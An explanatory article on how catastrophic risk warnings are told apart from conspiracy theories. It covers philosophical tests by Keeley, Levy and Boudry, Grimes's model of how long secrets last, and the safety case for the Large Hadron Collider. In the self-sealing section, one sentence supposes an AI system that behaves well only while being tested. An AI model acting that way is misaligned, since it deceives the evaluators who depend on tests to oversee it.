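# How legitimate catastrophic risk claims are distinguished from conspiracy theories

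## Risk claims, conspiracy theories and how they get confused

A catastrophic risk claim is a claim that some event or technology could, with a stated or implied probability, cause mass death or the collapse of society. A conspiracy theory, in the plainest sense, attributes events to a group acting together in secret. People make both kinds of claim about the same subjects, such as pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), and both can sound outlandish at first. Scientists, journalists and online platforms have to tell them apart, usually before the evidence is complete, and they have mistaken each for the other.

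In December 2022, the US Congress wrote a definition similar to the first one into the U.S. Code. Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events large enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. It included threats of "varying likelihood", so an event need not be probable to count. The same law ordered a federal assessment of these risks, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*.

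### Two senses of "conspiracy theory"

"Conspiracy theory" is harder to define, because people use the term in two senses. In the neutral sense, a conspiracy theory is any explanation, true or false, that attributes events to a group acting together in secret. Most philosophers who work on the subject prefer a definition of this kind, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Conspiracy Theories*. The philosopher M. Dentith's definition, for example, requires only a group of conspirators, secrecy and a shared goal. It is broad enough to include the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001, since the hijackers plotted in secret, and a correct guess that one's friends are planning a surprise party.

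In the neutral sense, a conspiracy theory is any explanation that cites a conspiracy. In the pejorative sense, it is also one that people hold against the evidence or protect from it. In 1972, burglars working for President Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices, and Nixon and his aides covered up the link. An account of this affair, known as Watergate, is a conspiracy theory only in the neutral sense. Philosophers disagree over whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class (generalism) or only one by one (particularism), and part of their disagreement results from this ambiguity. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, call the dispute as it stands merely verbal.

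Outside philosophy, the term "conspiracy theory" is usually pejorative. In *What is a Conspiracy Theory?*, Napolitano and Reuter (2021) asked 50 online participants to list three conditions that something must meet to be a conspiracy theory. Many answered with words like "untrue", "farfetched" and "crazy", and only four mentioned a conspiracy. Three coders, working independently, judged that 66%, 74% and 70% of participants had a negative notion of the term.

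Two further experiments separated the label "conspiracy theory" from the presence of a conspiracy. In the first, a man says that aliens built the Inca temple of Coricancha, that everyone knew it at the time, and that most of the evidence has since been lost. The story involves no plot, but participants still thought "conspiracy theory" a fitting description, with an average rating of 1.25 on a scale from −3 to 3. For the second, Napolitano and Reuter moved Watergate to 1980s Argentina, where a president is accused of secretly ordering a burglary at a political party's building. Participants mostly accepted the label if they learned that the accusation was false, and mostly rejected it if they learned that it was true. The samples were small, and Napolitano and Reuter concede that some readers may have imagined a cover-up behind the alien story. Even so, many people seem to use the label to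 mean roughly "far-fetched and unproven".

That matters for warnings of disaster. The philosopher David Coady would give up the term, because its pejorative sense lets people wave away justified accusations of plotting. Napolitano and Reuter doubt that this is what the label is mainly for, since their participants seemed to judge the story first and pick the label afterwards. They would keep "conspiracy theory" for accounts with defects of evidence and use "conspiratorial explanation" for the neutral sense. Neither side has risk claims in mind, but the alien experiment points to a problem there too. If listeners will apply the label to a story without conspirators because it strikes them as absurd, they can apply it to a warning without conspirators for the same reason. (This is an inference: the experiment was about a temple.)

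### Different questions, different evidence

Catastrophic risk claims are about what could happen, and conspiracy theories are about who is secretly responsible, so they call for different evidence. Astronomers work out an asteroid's path from repeated measurements of its position, while investigators established the Watergate cover-up from testimony, payments and tape recordings.

So whether a claim involves a plot is one matter, and how good the evidence for it is is another:

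| | Well supported | Poorly supported |
|---|---|---|
| **With a plot** | Watergate: the president's men covered up their part in a burglary | The moon-landing hoax: NASA staged the first landing |
| **Without a plot** | Asteroid impact: a large body could strike the Earth | The food scare: genetically modified crops on the market make people ill |

In the asteroid cell, astronomers' evidence supports a probability of impact, which may be tiny. Their first observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 left a small but non-negligible chance of an impact in December 2032, as the Global Challenges Foundation recounts in *Near Earth Asteroids*. Later observations all but ruled out the collision. The early warning was still sound because it matched the evidence available at the time.

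The claim that modified foods cause health problems is hard to classify. Napolitano and Reuter note that the philosopher Juha Räikkä treats it as a typical conspiracy theory, yet the claim itself is about biology. Someone can add a plot, such as seed companies buying the regulators, but toxicologists can test the health claim without settling anything about the companies.

Claims also move between cells. In the summer of 1972 the accusation against Nixon's staff was thinly documented, and a careful reader could reasonably have placed it on the right of the table. Some claims belong to both kinds at once. A warning that a sect is secretly preparing to release a lethal virus is a catastrophic risk claim and, in the neutral sense, a conspiracy theory, so it needs evidence about both the virus and the sect.

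### Why people mix them up

People confuse catastrophic risk claims with conspiracy theories partly because the two are similar in tone. Both are alarming, and both require the listener to take seriously something far outside daily experience. A person with no training in virology or orbital mechanics who hears that millions may die can judge the claim by little except how strange it sounds and who is making it.

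Conspiracy theories and catastrophic risk claims are also both hard to test, for reasons that look similar. Competent conspirators hide their tracks, so a shortage of evidence is roughly what one should expect if the plot is real. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Keeley accepts this up to a point, but adds that a theory loses credibility when a diligent search fails where similar searches in similar cases have succeeded. With a rare catastrophe, the evidence is missing because the event has not happened. An event with a 1% chance of occurring each year has about a 60% chance of not occurring in fifty years, so its absence over that period is only weak evidence against the risk. In both cases, a believer can say that the lack of evidence is to be expected. But someone warning of a rare event can often point to other things to check, such as craters,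 near misses or the behaviour of a system in the laboratory.

Both conspiracy theories and risk claims can also conflict with authority. Coady defines conspiracy theories by their opposition to the official explanation of the time. People who warn of a danger often contradict a ministry or manufacturer that has called something safe. But opposition to officials is a poor guide to telling the two apart, because officials sometimes make claims about catastrophic risks and conspiracies themselves. Congress included supervolcanoes and emerging technologies in federal law as catastrophic risks, and the official account of 11 September is that the attackers conspired.

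Risk claims are probably confused with conspiracy theories most often because people add alleged plots to the risk claims. People who accept a risk claim can allege that someone is hiding the danger, and people who reject it can allege that someone invented the danger.

In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler found the major American cigarette makers guilty of civil fraud and racketeering for conspiring over decades to deceive the public about the risks of smoking, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court upheld part of the findings and vacated part, according to the summary of *United States v. Philip Morris USA* by Tobacco Control Laws, a legal database. Anyone who had said in earlier decades that the companies were concealing the effects of smoking would have been offering a true conspiracy theory, in the neutral sense of the term.

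Climate change has attracted the opposite accusation. *Climate change conspiracy theories* (Uscinski, Douglas and Lewandowsky, 2017) describes sceptics who believe that scientists are faking their data and that the United Nations, liberals or communists want a pretext for controlling the population. In a 2013 poll, almost 40% of Americans called climate change a hoax. The paper leaves open whether all such sceptics are prone to conspiracy thinking. Some may dislike the proposed policies and allege a plot because they have few other ways to argue against a scientific consensus.

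The accusations "they are hiding the danger" and "they invented the danger" require different evidence. The first presupposes that the danger is real, so it needs evidence of both the danger and the concealment, and refuting one does not refute the other. For example, if cigarette makers had been candid, smoking would have killed just as many of the people who kept smoking. The second requires that the danger be absent or grossly exaggerated, so good evidence of the danger is enough to refute it, whatever the alleged inventors' motives.

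Contradictory conspiracy theories about COVID-19 appeared within weeks. In *A Bioweapon or a Hoax?*, Imhoff and Lamberty (2020) cite an American survey from early March 2020 in which 49% thought the epidemic was man-made, 44% thought the threat was exaggerated for political reasons and 13% thought the virus was a hoax. In their own first study, of 220 Americans later that month, people who agreed more with the hoax story also tended to agree more with the man-made story (a correlation of 0.51), although a harmless virus would be of little use as a weapon. Average agreement with both stories was low, so part of that correlation may come from people who rejected both. Those who leaned towards the hoax story reported less handwashing and distancing, while those who leaned towards deliberate creation reported more hoarding and more use of alternative remedies.

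Imhoff and Lamberty's measure of belief in a man-made virus only roughly separated conspiracy belief from suspicion of a laboratory origin. It combined two statements about sinister intent with one about whether the virus came from a laboratory. A respondent who suspected that people made the virus without evil intent would have scored as somewhat conspiratorial.

### Two kinds of error, three groups of sorters

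People judging catastrophic risk claims can make two kinds of error. They can treat a serious claim as a conspiracy theory or as nonsense (wrongful dismissal), or treat a baseless claim as a serious risk (wrongful acceptance). Whether a judgment was an error depends on the evidence available at the time, so believing a well-supported asteroid warning is not wrongful acceptance, even if the asteroid misses.

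Psychologists who study belief in conspiracies describe a similar pair of errors. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020), an essay on the Blog of the APA, sets out the evolutionary version: for our ancestors, missing a real conspiracy did more harm than suspecting an imaginary one, so we err towards suspicion, much as engineers build smoke detectors that sometimes go off over burnt toast. People often extend this comparison to catastrophes, and how far the relative harms of the two errors justify this is a separate question. But someone who wrongly suspects that scientists invented a danger will dismiss it, so excessive alertness to conspiracies can lead people to wrongly dismiss risks.

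Scientists, journalists and online platforms do most of the public work of separating legitimate risk claims from conspiracy theories. Each applies filters, meaning any procedure that people or software use to decide whether to hear, report, label, demote or remove a claim.

Philosophers had long looked for a property that all science has and all pseudoscience lacks. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the possibility that an observation could prove a theory wrong, but critics replied that astrology is falsifiable and has failed its tests (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*). The sociologist Thomas Gieryn set that search aside in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). He studied what scientists do when they draw the line, and how they publicly justify their decisions about who and what gets into their journals,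 conferences, grant programmes and university posts. He called this boundary work. In the wider sense used here, the term covers the arguments and practices by which people mark some claims as science or serious inquiry and others as outside it.

One of his cases is phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal a person's mental faculties. The public in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh regarded its champion, George Combe, as a scientist, but the city's anatomists did not want him counted as one. Part of the case against him rested on evidence. Combe held that the cerebellum governed sexual activity and was larger in men, but the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, so Hamilton's measurements did not refute it. Hamilton also questioned phrenology's standing among experts,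 challenging Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on it. Combe replied that the experts had already shown their contempt and could not judge fairly, told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, and compared himself to Galileo.

Combe failed to win phrenology a secure place in scientific institutions. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of Logic, and the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls. The Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely admitted phrenological questions for discussion, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a section. Physiologists adopted some ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, phrenology's founder, but did not accept Combe as a colleague.

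Gieryn argues that the anatomists had reputations, a division of academic labour and a truce with the Church to protect, though he does not accuse them of bad faith. They were also right that bumps on the skull do not reveal a person's mental faculties. Boundary work is hard to assess because people can have interests to protect and still be right. Hamilton's measurements were evidence about whether phrenology was correct, whereas locking phrenologists out of a lecture hall would have worked equally well against a correct theory.

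Journalists have less power over what counts as knowledge but more over what the public hears. They decide whether to report a claim, which experts to quote beside it, and whether to call it a warning or a conspiracy theory in the headline. Many readers will know the claim only from that coverage.

Platforms act on individual posts, far more than any newsroom could read. They can remove a post, attach a note to it, leave it alone, or demote it, which means showing it to fewer people without taking it down. Whoever wrote the post may never find out that it was demoted.

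## Tests based on the structure of the claim

Moderators and readers cannot investigate every alleged plot, so philosophers have looked for features of the theory itself that would justify doubting it before anyone examines the evidence. The tests they have proposed work well on the standard crank theories, but each also counts against at least one conspiracy that turned out to be real.

### Distrust that keeps spreading

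Brian Keeley proposed the best-known test in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), after rejecting some easier ones because they would also rule out real conspiracies. The theories people scoff at usually contradict an official account, allege sinister motives, connect seemingly unrelated events and concern closely guarded secrets. They also rely on what Keeley calls errant data, details that the official account leaves unexplained or that seem to contradict it. Watergate has all of these features, and so does the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels.

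Keeley does not fault conspiracy theories for being unfalsifiable, either. Physicists can require a theory of neutrinos to be falsifiable because neutrinos do not try to avoid detection. Nixon did try, so an investigator who dropped the Watergate theory at the first contrary evidence would have been deceived by the cover-up.

Keeley objects to how much distrust it takes to keep believing a theory while searches for evidence keep failing. His main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. In one popular alternative theory, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) was watching the bombers, bungled the operation and then hid its failure. Keeley grants that this is not absurd, since law-enforcement agencies have covered up blunders before. At first, the theory requires only some ATF agents and their superiors to be involved. But the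 FBI investigated and reported no such plot, so the believer must conclude that the FBI is involved too, along with any reporters who found out and kept quiet. Eventually the believer distrusts so many sources of evidence that little remains to support any belief, including this one. Keeley's extreme case is Holocaust denial, since conspirators who could fake the Holocaust could also have faked the whole Second World War.

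The test does worse on the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic-surveillance service. Keeley's paper opens with a quiz of familiar conspiracy theories, including the claim that the NSA monitors and records all transatlantic communications. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed mass surveillance that included taps on fibre-optic cables. Others had tried to expose NSA surveillance before him. Hagen (2022) recounts in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported the allegation and Congress got involved, but little came of it. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, had no more success.

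So by 2012 a believer had to explain why neither Congress nor the newspapers had confirmed the story, which counts against it on Keeley's test. But the explanation was mostly that nobody had proof and few people were paying attention, and an institution can fail to confirm a plot for those reasons without being part of it.

Keeley places the limit where a theory requires "more skepticism than we can stomach", but gives no precise threshold. The test is also less useful for small plots, since three companies can fix prices without accomplices in agencies such as the FBI. It works best on old theories that investigators have repeatedly examined, though a reader should still check whether the investigators really looked.

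### Conflict with the experts

Neil Levy's test is whether an explanation conflicts with the account of the relevant epistemic authorities, meaning the people and institutions best placed to know, regardless of how many accomplices it would require. In *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories* (2007), he treats this conflict as typical of conspiracy theories and argues that accepting such a theory is almost never rational, for intellectuals as well as for laypeople. The authorities have to be properly constituted, which means they are trained people who publish their methods and can catch one another's mistakes. Levy's reason for relying on them is that hardly anyone knows much alone. A chemist depends on colleagues, journals and instruments that other people built, and one who breaks with all of them loses the means of checking the theory that caused the break.

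This test works well on the claim that the moon landing was faked, because the relevant experts included people who would have been eager to expose a fake. Agreement among rivals is much better evidence than an agency's account of its own actions. Hagen cites the sociologist Ted Goertzel's point that Soviet astronomers tracked the mission.

This test works badly on the case of the FBI's forensic laboratory. The physicist David Grimes (2016) recounts in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* that Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about faulty forensic work between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored him. A later official review found that at least 26 of the 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony. A defendant who said in 1995 that the laboratory was passing off bad science and hiding the fact would have been right, despite contradicting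 the obvious experts.

Levy could reply that a laboratory answering mainly to its own superiors was never properly constituted. That seems fair, but laypeople would then have to investigate the experts, when deferring to experts was meant to spare them an investigation. In *Expertise and conspiracy theories*, Dentith similarly argues that Levy accepts the appearance of authority in place of expertise. People can also fake that appearance, and *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) argues that fabricated official accounts mislead experts as well as the public. Dominant institutions also sometimes put forward conspiracy theories, which Matthew Shields treats as a separate class in *Rethinking Conspiracy Theories*. A test for conflict with authority will tend to miss these.

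### Self-sealing theories

In a self-sealing theory, missing or contrary evidence counts as further proof of the plot. Maarten Boudry and Giulia Napolitano both consider this the central defect of conspiracy theories, though they differ on where it lies.

Boudry places the reason for suspicion in the theory itself. *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (2022) starts from an asymmetry between causes and effects in nature. Ordinary events tend to leave many traces, so later investigators can usually find some. Conspirators remove real traces and plant false ones, so a theory about them predicts both a lack of evidence for it and the presence of evidence against it.

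His earlier essay for the Blog of the APA includes a recipe for making such a theory about any event. The theorist calls the official story a cover-up, collects its loose ends, and blames somebody who benefited. If no evidence turns up, the theorist says the conspirators hid it, and if critics object, the theorist calls them accomplices or dupes. The recipe works equally well whether or not there was a plot, so a theory produced this way is not evidence of a plot.

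Boudry's test case is the claim that explosives planted in advance brought down the World Trade Center. Preparing buildings of that size for demolition can take weeks or months, and no employee or visitor noticed anything suspicious. A believer can answer that the plotters were very careful. Boudry's rule of thumb is to abandon a conspiracy theory once it can be defended only by assuming extraordinarily clever and powerful conspirators.

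Each thorough search that finds nothing makes a plot less likely to be real. If an investigator gives a plot a 10% chance of being real, and thinks a thorough search would miss a real plot 60% of the time, one failed search lowers the chance to about 6%. Ten failed searches lower it to below 0.1%, if each had an independent chance of success. A believer can keep it at 10% only by assuming that no search could ever catch the conspirators, but conspirators that skilled were less likely to exist in the first place.

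A search that finds nothing can't make a conspiracy more probable, because finding nothing is at least as likely when there is nothing to find. Keeley goes too far when he writes that contrary evidence and missing evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" a conspiracy theory. Contrary evidence supports the theory only if that evidence is more likely with a conspiracy than without one, as when two suspects give the same alibi word for word.

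Napolitano (2021), as Dentith and Tsapos (2024) summarise her account in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, defines conspiracy theories as self-sealing beliefs that are irrational to hold. She calls this evidential self-insulation, which means believing in a plot in such a way that no counter-evidence would change one's mind. The defect is in how a person holds the belief, so two people could accept the same story about the World Trade Center, and only the one who would never give it up would have a conspiracy theory in her sense.

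The FBI's COINTELPRO, a secret programme to infiltrate and disrupt domestic political groups, is a hard case for Boudry's version. Activists in the 1960s who correctly suspected something of the kind had little proof, as their theory predicted. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* recounts that the proof came from burglars who stole files from an FBI field office and gave them to the press. Boudry allows for such cases by saying that a failed search shouldn't deter anyone in the early stages, but he admits that no clear line marks where those stages end.

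Napolitano can handle COINTELPRO more easily, since an activist who would have accepted the findings of an honest inquiry was not self-insulated. But her test is hard to apply in practice, because it depends on how a person would respond to evidence they haven't yet seen. Neither a journalist nor classifying software can determine that from a single post, though an interviewer can at least ask what would change the person's mind.

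### Do real conspiracies defeat every general rule?

Particularists think these failures were to be expected. Charles Pigden, whom Dentith and Tsapos call the first particularist, has long argued that a policy of never believing conspiracy theories would be disastrous, because people in power do plot and citizens who followed the policy could not uncover their plots. Dentith adds that anyone asking what, if anything, is wrong with believing conspiracy theories should not begin by defining them as suspect. Dentith grants that some features make a theory look suspicious, but points out that suspicious-looking theories sometimes turn out to be true once somebody investigates. Keeley now takes a similar view. In *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*, Dentith and Keeley call the search for a simple sorting test "a mug's game".

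Watergate and COINTELPRO show that the rule has exceptions, but it could still hold as a rule of thumb. If one theory in fifty of a certain type turned out to be true, it would be sensible to doubt the next one at first, and also to investigate it when the stakes were high. Nobody knows the actual proportion, because measuring it would require a fair sample of conspiracy theories with a reliable verdict on each.

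In *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, Noordhof (2025) identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them, without condemning the rest. He argues that particularism conflicts even with this modest position.

Boudry and Napolitano (2023) argue that either side of the dispute between particularists and generalists can win by choosing a definition, because the neutral sense of "conspiracy theory" makes particularism trivially true and the pejorative sense makes generalism trivially true. Two philosophers could agree about the evidence for every alleged plot and still take opposite sides. Boudry and Napolitano would rather drop the dispute and distinguish "lumpers", who look for patterns among bad conspiracy theories, from "splitters", who concentrate on the differences, with most people somewhere in between.

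Dentith and Tsapos reply that particularists argue for their definition rather than merely stipulating it. Dentith defends the neutral definition in a book chapter as the more useful starting point for research. Particularists also disagree among themselves. Hagen, like Coady, counts a theory as a conspiracy theory only if it opposes an official account, though both still want such theories judged one by one. Dentith and Tsapos see "lumpers" and "splitters" as little more than new names for the old camps. They also doubt that Boudry and Napolitano can claim neutrality, since both have published accounts that treat conspiracy theories as defective.

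Both pairs have a point, but the choice of definition makes little difference to someone assessing an actual claim, because they have to check the evidence either way.

Philosophers still disagree about how much doubt is reasonable before a claim is checked. *Some problems with particularism* (Harris 2022) defines conspiracy theories by their opposition to epistemic authorities and uses that definition to defend a version of generalism. Thorpe and Kallestrup call the old dispute verbal, but try to revive it with a definition on which the testimony of better-placed people undermines a conspiracy theory. Both proposals refine Levy's idea and share its problem of identifying who is better placed. Generalists often describe their position as only provisional scepticism. Speakers at AAP (2026), a philosophy conference held in July, argued that this description is misleading and that the position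 can't be so weak.

### How long can a secret hold?

"Someone would have talked" is probably the most common objection to large conspiracy theories. Grimes tried to put numbers on it. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same small chance p of giving it away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that nobody does so in that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant rate and assumes that a single leak exposes the plot. The chance of exposure by year t is then:

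1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

If p = 0.000004 (four in a million) and t = 10 years, the chance of a leak with 1,000 people is about 0.4% a year, and the chance of exposure within the decade is about 4%. With 100,000 people, the chances are about 33% a year and about 96% over the decade.

Grimes's later correction did not change his published formula for a constant N. The original paper also applied that formula to plots whose members die off, where N changes. Within a week, readers in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) were discussing a "basic mathematical flaw". One result was that a plot's chance of having been exposed could fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the product of time and rate with an integral, which adds up the changing rate over time. The two are equal when N is constant.

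The formula has another oddity, though it matters less. It treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year, so that average can't exceed one. Even a plot involving the whole world would therefore take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This is partly why Grimes's results for the largest plots are so close together, at 3.7 years for a faked moon landing with 411,000 participants and 3.2 years for a suppressed cancer cure with 714,000. Counting leaks properly would raise the earlier 96% figure to 98% and leave the 4% figure unchanged.

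The value of p matters far more. Grimes estimated it from three scandals: the NSA programme that Snowden revealed, the FBI laboratory, and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama without properly treating them. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from that. The NSA case, which involved 30,000 people over six years, gave the lowest estimate, about 4.1 in a million. The estimate from the FBI case was about 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest so that his assumptions would favour the conspirators.

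But all three secrets came out. Secrets that people are still keeping can't enter the sample, and including them would lower the estimate. This objection, which Hagen makes following Coady, is the most damaging one. If only one of ten secret programmes the size of the NSA's leaks within six years, someone who sees only that leak and reasons as Grimes did will assume that such programmes have a 50% chance of exposure in that time. The true figure is about 10%, which corresponds to a p of roughly 0.6 in a million.

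| People who know | Exposed within 10 years, p = 4 in a million | Exposed within 10 years, p = 0.6 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 96% | 44% |

The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Grimes concedes that using exposed cases may bias the estimate, but thinks p is probably higher for most conspiracies, since even small ones such as Watergate came out quickly. But Watergate is also an exposed case, so relying on it may introduce the same bias.

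Hagen also disputes Grimes's values for N. Grimes counts all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its 1965 peak as moon-landing conspirators. Hagen suggests that a few hundred people might have been in a position to reveal a hoax, and with 300 the formula gives only about a 1% chance of exposure in ten years. But Grimes also inflated N when estimating p, which partly offsets the exaggeration. Most of the 30,000 NSA employees presumably knew nothing of the programme. If only 300 knew, p would be about 100 times higher, and 300 hoaxers with that p would face a 69% chance of exposure in ten years.

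Hagen's objection about Tuskegee also makes little difference. Grimes counted 25 years of secrecy, starting in 1947, because he held that the study became unethical only when doctors withheld penicillin. Hagen rightly objects that doctors were deceiving the men from 1932. Using the full 40 years lowers p to about 2.6 in a million, which still gives a conspiracy of 100,000 people a 90% chance of exposure within a decade. Hagen also argues that the case alone refutes Grimes, since by Grimes's own count 6,700 people kept the secret for four decades. But the formula gives a group of that size about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret that long, so one such case is not very surprising.

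Tuskegee does contradict the paper's summary, which says that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". Grimes's own numbers don't support that. With p at four in a million, 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping their secret for more than 170 years. The summary makes sense only by a very strict standard, such as the limit of a 5% chance of exposure that the paper uses in places.

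The assumption that one leak is enough is also doubtful. Klein, Drake and Binney all talked before Snowden, who succeeded largely because he brought documents. Peter Buxtun, the health official who exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, had tried several times before. Earlier, a group of Black professionals had sent an editorial about the study to the New York Times and the Washington Post, and nothing happened. Exposure therefore depends on the chance that someone leaks proof that people accept, which is lower than the chance that someone talks.

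Despite these objections, it is still useful to estimate how many people a theory requires, because for a given p, a secret is far harder to keep when it depends on 100,000 people than on 1,000. The formula is much less useful for assigning a probability to any particular plot.

### When a claim alleges no plot

Most catastrophic risk claims don't allege a plot. When a volcanologist warns of a huge eruption, the number of people who could leak a secret has no bearing on whether it will happen. Grimes's model applies only if someone replies that volcanologists made the danger up. He tested the equivalent claim about climate change, that it is a hoax. If only the roughly 29,000 published climate scientists were involved, the chance of exposure would reach 95% after about 27 years, subject to all the doubts about p.

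Keeley's test barely applies to the volcanologist's claim at first, because the volcanologist relies on public institutions and does not ask anyone to distrust them. But Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* (2025) points out that a theory that began without a conspiracy can acquire one later to explain away evidence against it. In the scare over genetically modified crops, for example, someone might respond to several laboratories' findings of no harm by saying that the seed companies paid off all the laboratories. The distrust is then spreading in the way Keeley describes, and that reply deserves the same suspicion as the Oklahoma City theory.

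Levy's test applies most directly to warnings of catastrophe, since experts can contradict a warning whether or not it alleges a plot. It is most useful where a field has studied the danger for decades. With a new technology, there may be no properly constituted body of experts, or the experts may be divided. In either case, neither the warning nor the reassurance conflicts with an expert consensus. It also matters whether experts have examined the danger and rejected it or have never studied it.

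The self-sealing test also applies to catastrophic risk claims, and more strictly than it does to conspiracy theories. Keeley excused investigators of plots from the usual demand for falsifiability because the people they investigate try to thwart them. A volcanologist can't use that excuse to explain quiet instruments, because volcanoes don't deliberately hide evidence, and ought to be able to name readings that would lower the estimated risk. The excuse applies only where the source of danger might hide evidence, as in warnings about an AI system that would behave well only while people were testing it. Missing evidence is then partly to be expected, but the person giving the warning should still say what a good enough test would find.

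## How scientists assess an improbable catastrophe

Scientists assessing a warning of catastrophe usually begin by describing how it would happen, in enough detail that a critic could point to a missing step. Next they look for an upper bound on the risk, either from theory or from similar events that have occurred many times in nature. Other people then check the argument, ideally people who are motivated to find a mistake in it. If there would be warning signs, scientists state which readings would raise or lower the estimate, then monitor for them. When there are no past events to count and little to monitor, they resort to asking experts for a numerical estimate.

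Not every claim can be assessed in all of these ways. Physicists found a very tight bound on one supposed danger from a particle collider. Astronomers can't rule out asteroid impacts in general, but they can track individual asteroids. The biologists who warned about mirror-image bacteria in 2024 have described a mechanism, but so far they have neither a bound on the risk nor a track record.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

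The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before the LHC started up, some people feared that it would make a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and consume the planet.

The fear of black holes at the LHC had a basis in speculative theories in which space has extra dimensions and gravity could become much stronger at very short range. In ordinary general relativity, gravity between two protons is far too weak to make a black hole at the LHC, where a single collision releases about as much energy as two mosquitoes colliding. Physicists who explored the extra-dimension theories weren't worried, because they expected any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s and nobody has directly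 observed. Some of them even proposed using the collider to test his prediction. Critics reasonably asked how anyone could assume the black holes would evaporate if the prediction still needed testing.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), commissioned by CERN's management, bases its assessment on cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly arrive from space. When a cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10^17 electronvolts hits a stationary proton, the collision is equivalent to one in the LHC. Only about 5 × 10^−14 particles of at least that energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth per second. But the Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10^18 square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10^22 of them have hit it. About 10^17 collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over its lifetime. Cosmic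 rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

This simple version of the argument has a flaw, which Ellis and colleagues acknowledge. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through the Earth. At the LHC, two beams collide head-on, and a black hole could emerge slowly enough to stay. Most black holes would carry an electric charge, since the quarks that formed them do, and matter would stop a charged one even at cosmic-ray speeds. The flaw therefore matters only for black holes that are both stable and neutral.

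Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined this remaining case by assuming that Hawking was wrong. They considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. When unsure, they chose the assumption least favourable to safety, so they assumed that black holes grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star.

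Their result depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the solar system ended naturally. If it is above about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no distance is dangerous. In the case with the fastest growth, a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun couldn't have lasted more than a few thousand years.

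The arguments also complement one another. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process very similar to the one behind Hawking radiation. If Hawking was wrong, the black hole would probably keep its charge, and the Earth's survival would count as evidence after all. The white-dwarf argument does not depend on either process working as expected.

Independent checking was weaker. Mangano co-wrote the paper on white dwarfs and also sat on the CERN panel that relied on it, so the panel's review of that paper was hardly independent. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal critique, adds that CERN's previous safety report, from 2003, had relied on black hole evaporation, and that the 2008 panel retreated almost entirely to cosmic rays. The panel also wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", which went further than Giddings and Mangano's finding of no risk "of any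 significance". Criticism of that wording is fair, since Giddings and Mangano had examined the possible danger at length. The change of argument is less damaging, because physicists responded to a weak point critics had found by replacing it with a stronger argument. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, later extended the analysis to a proposed collider with about seven times the energy and again excluded stable charged black holes.

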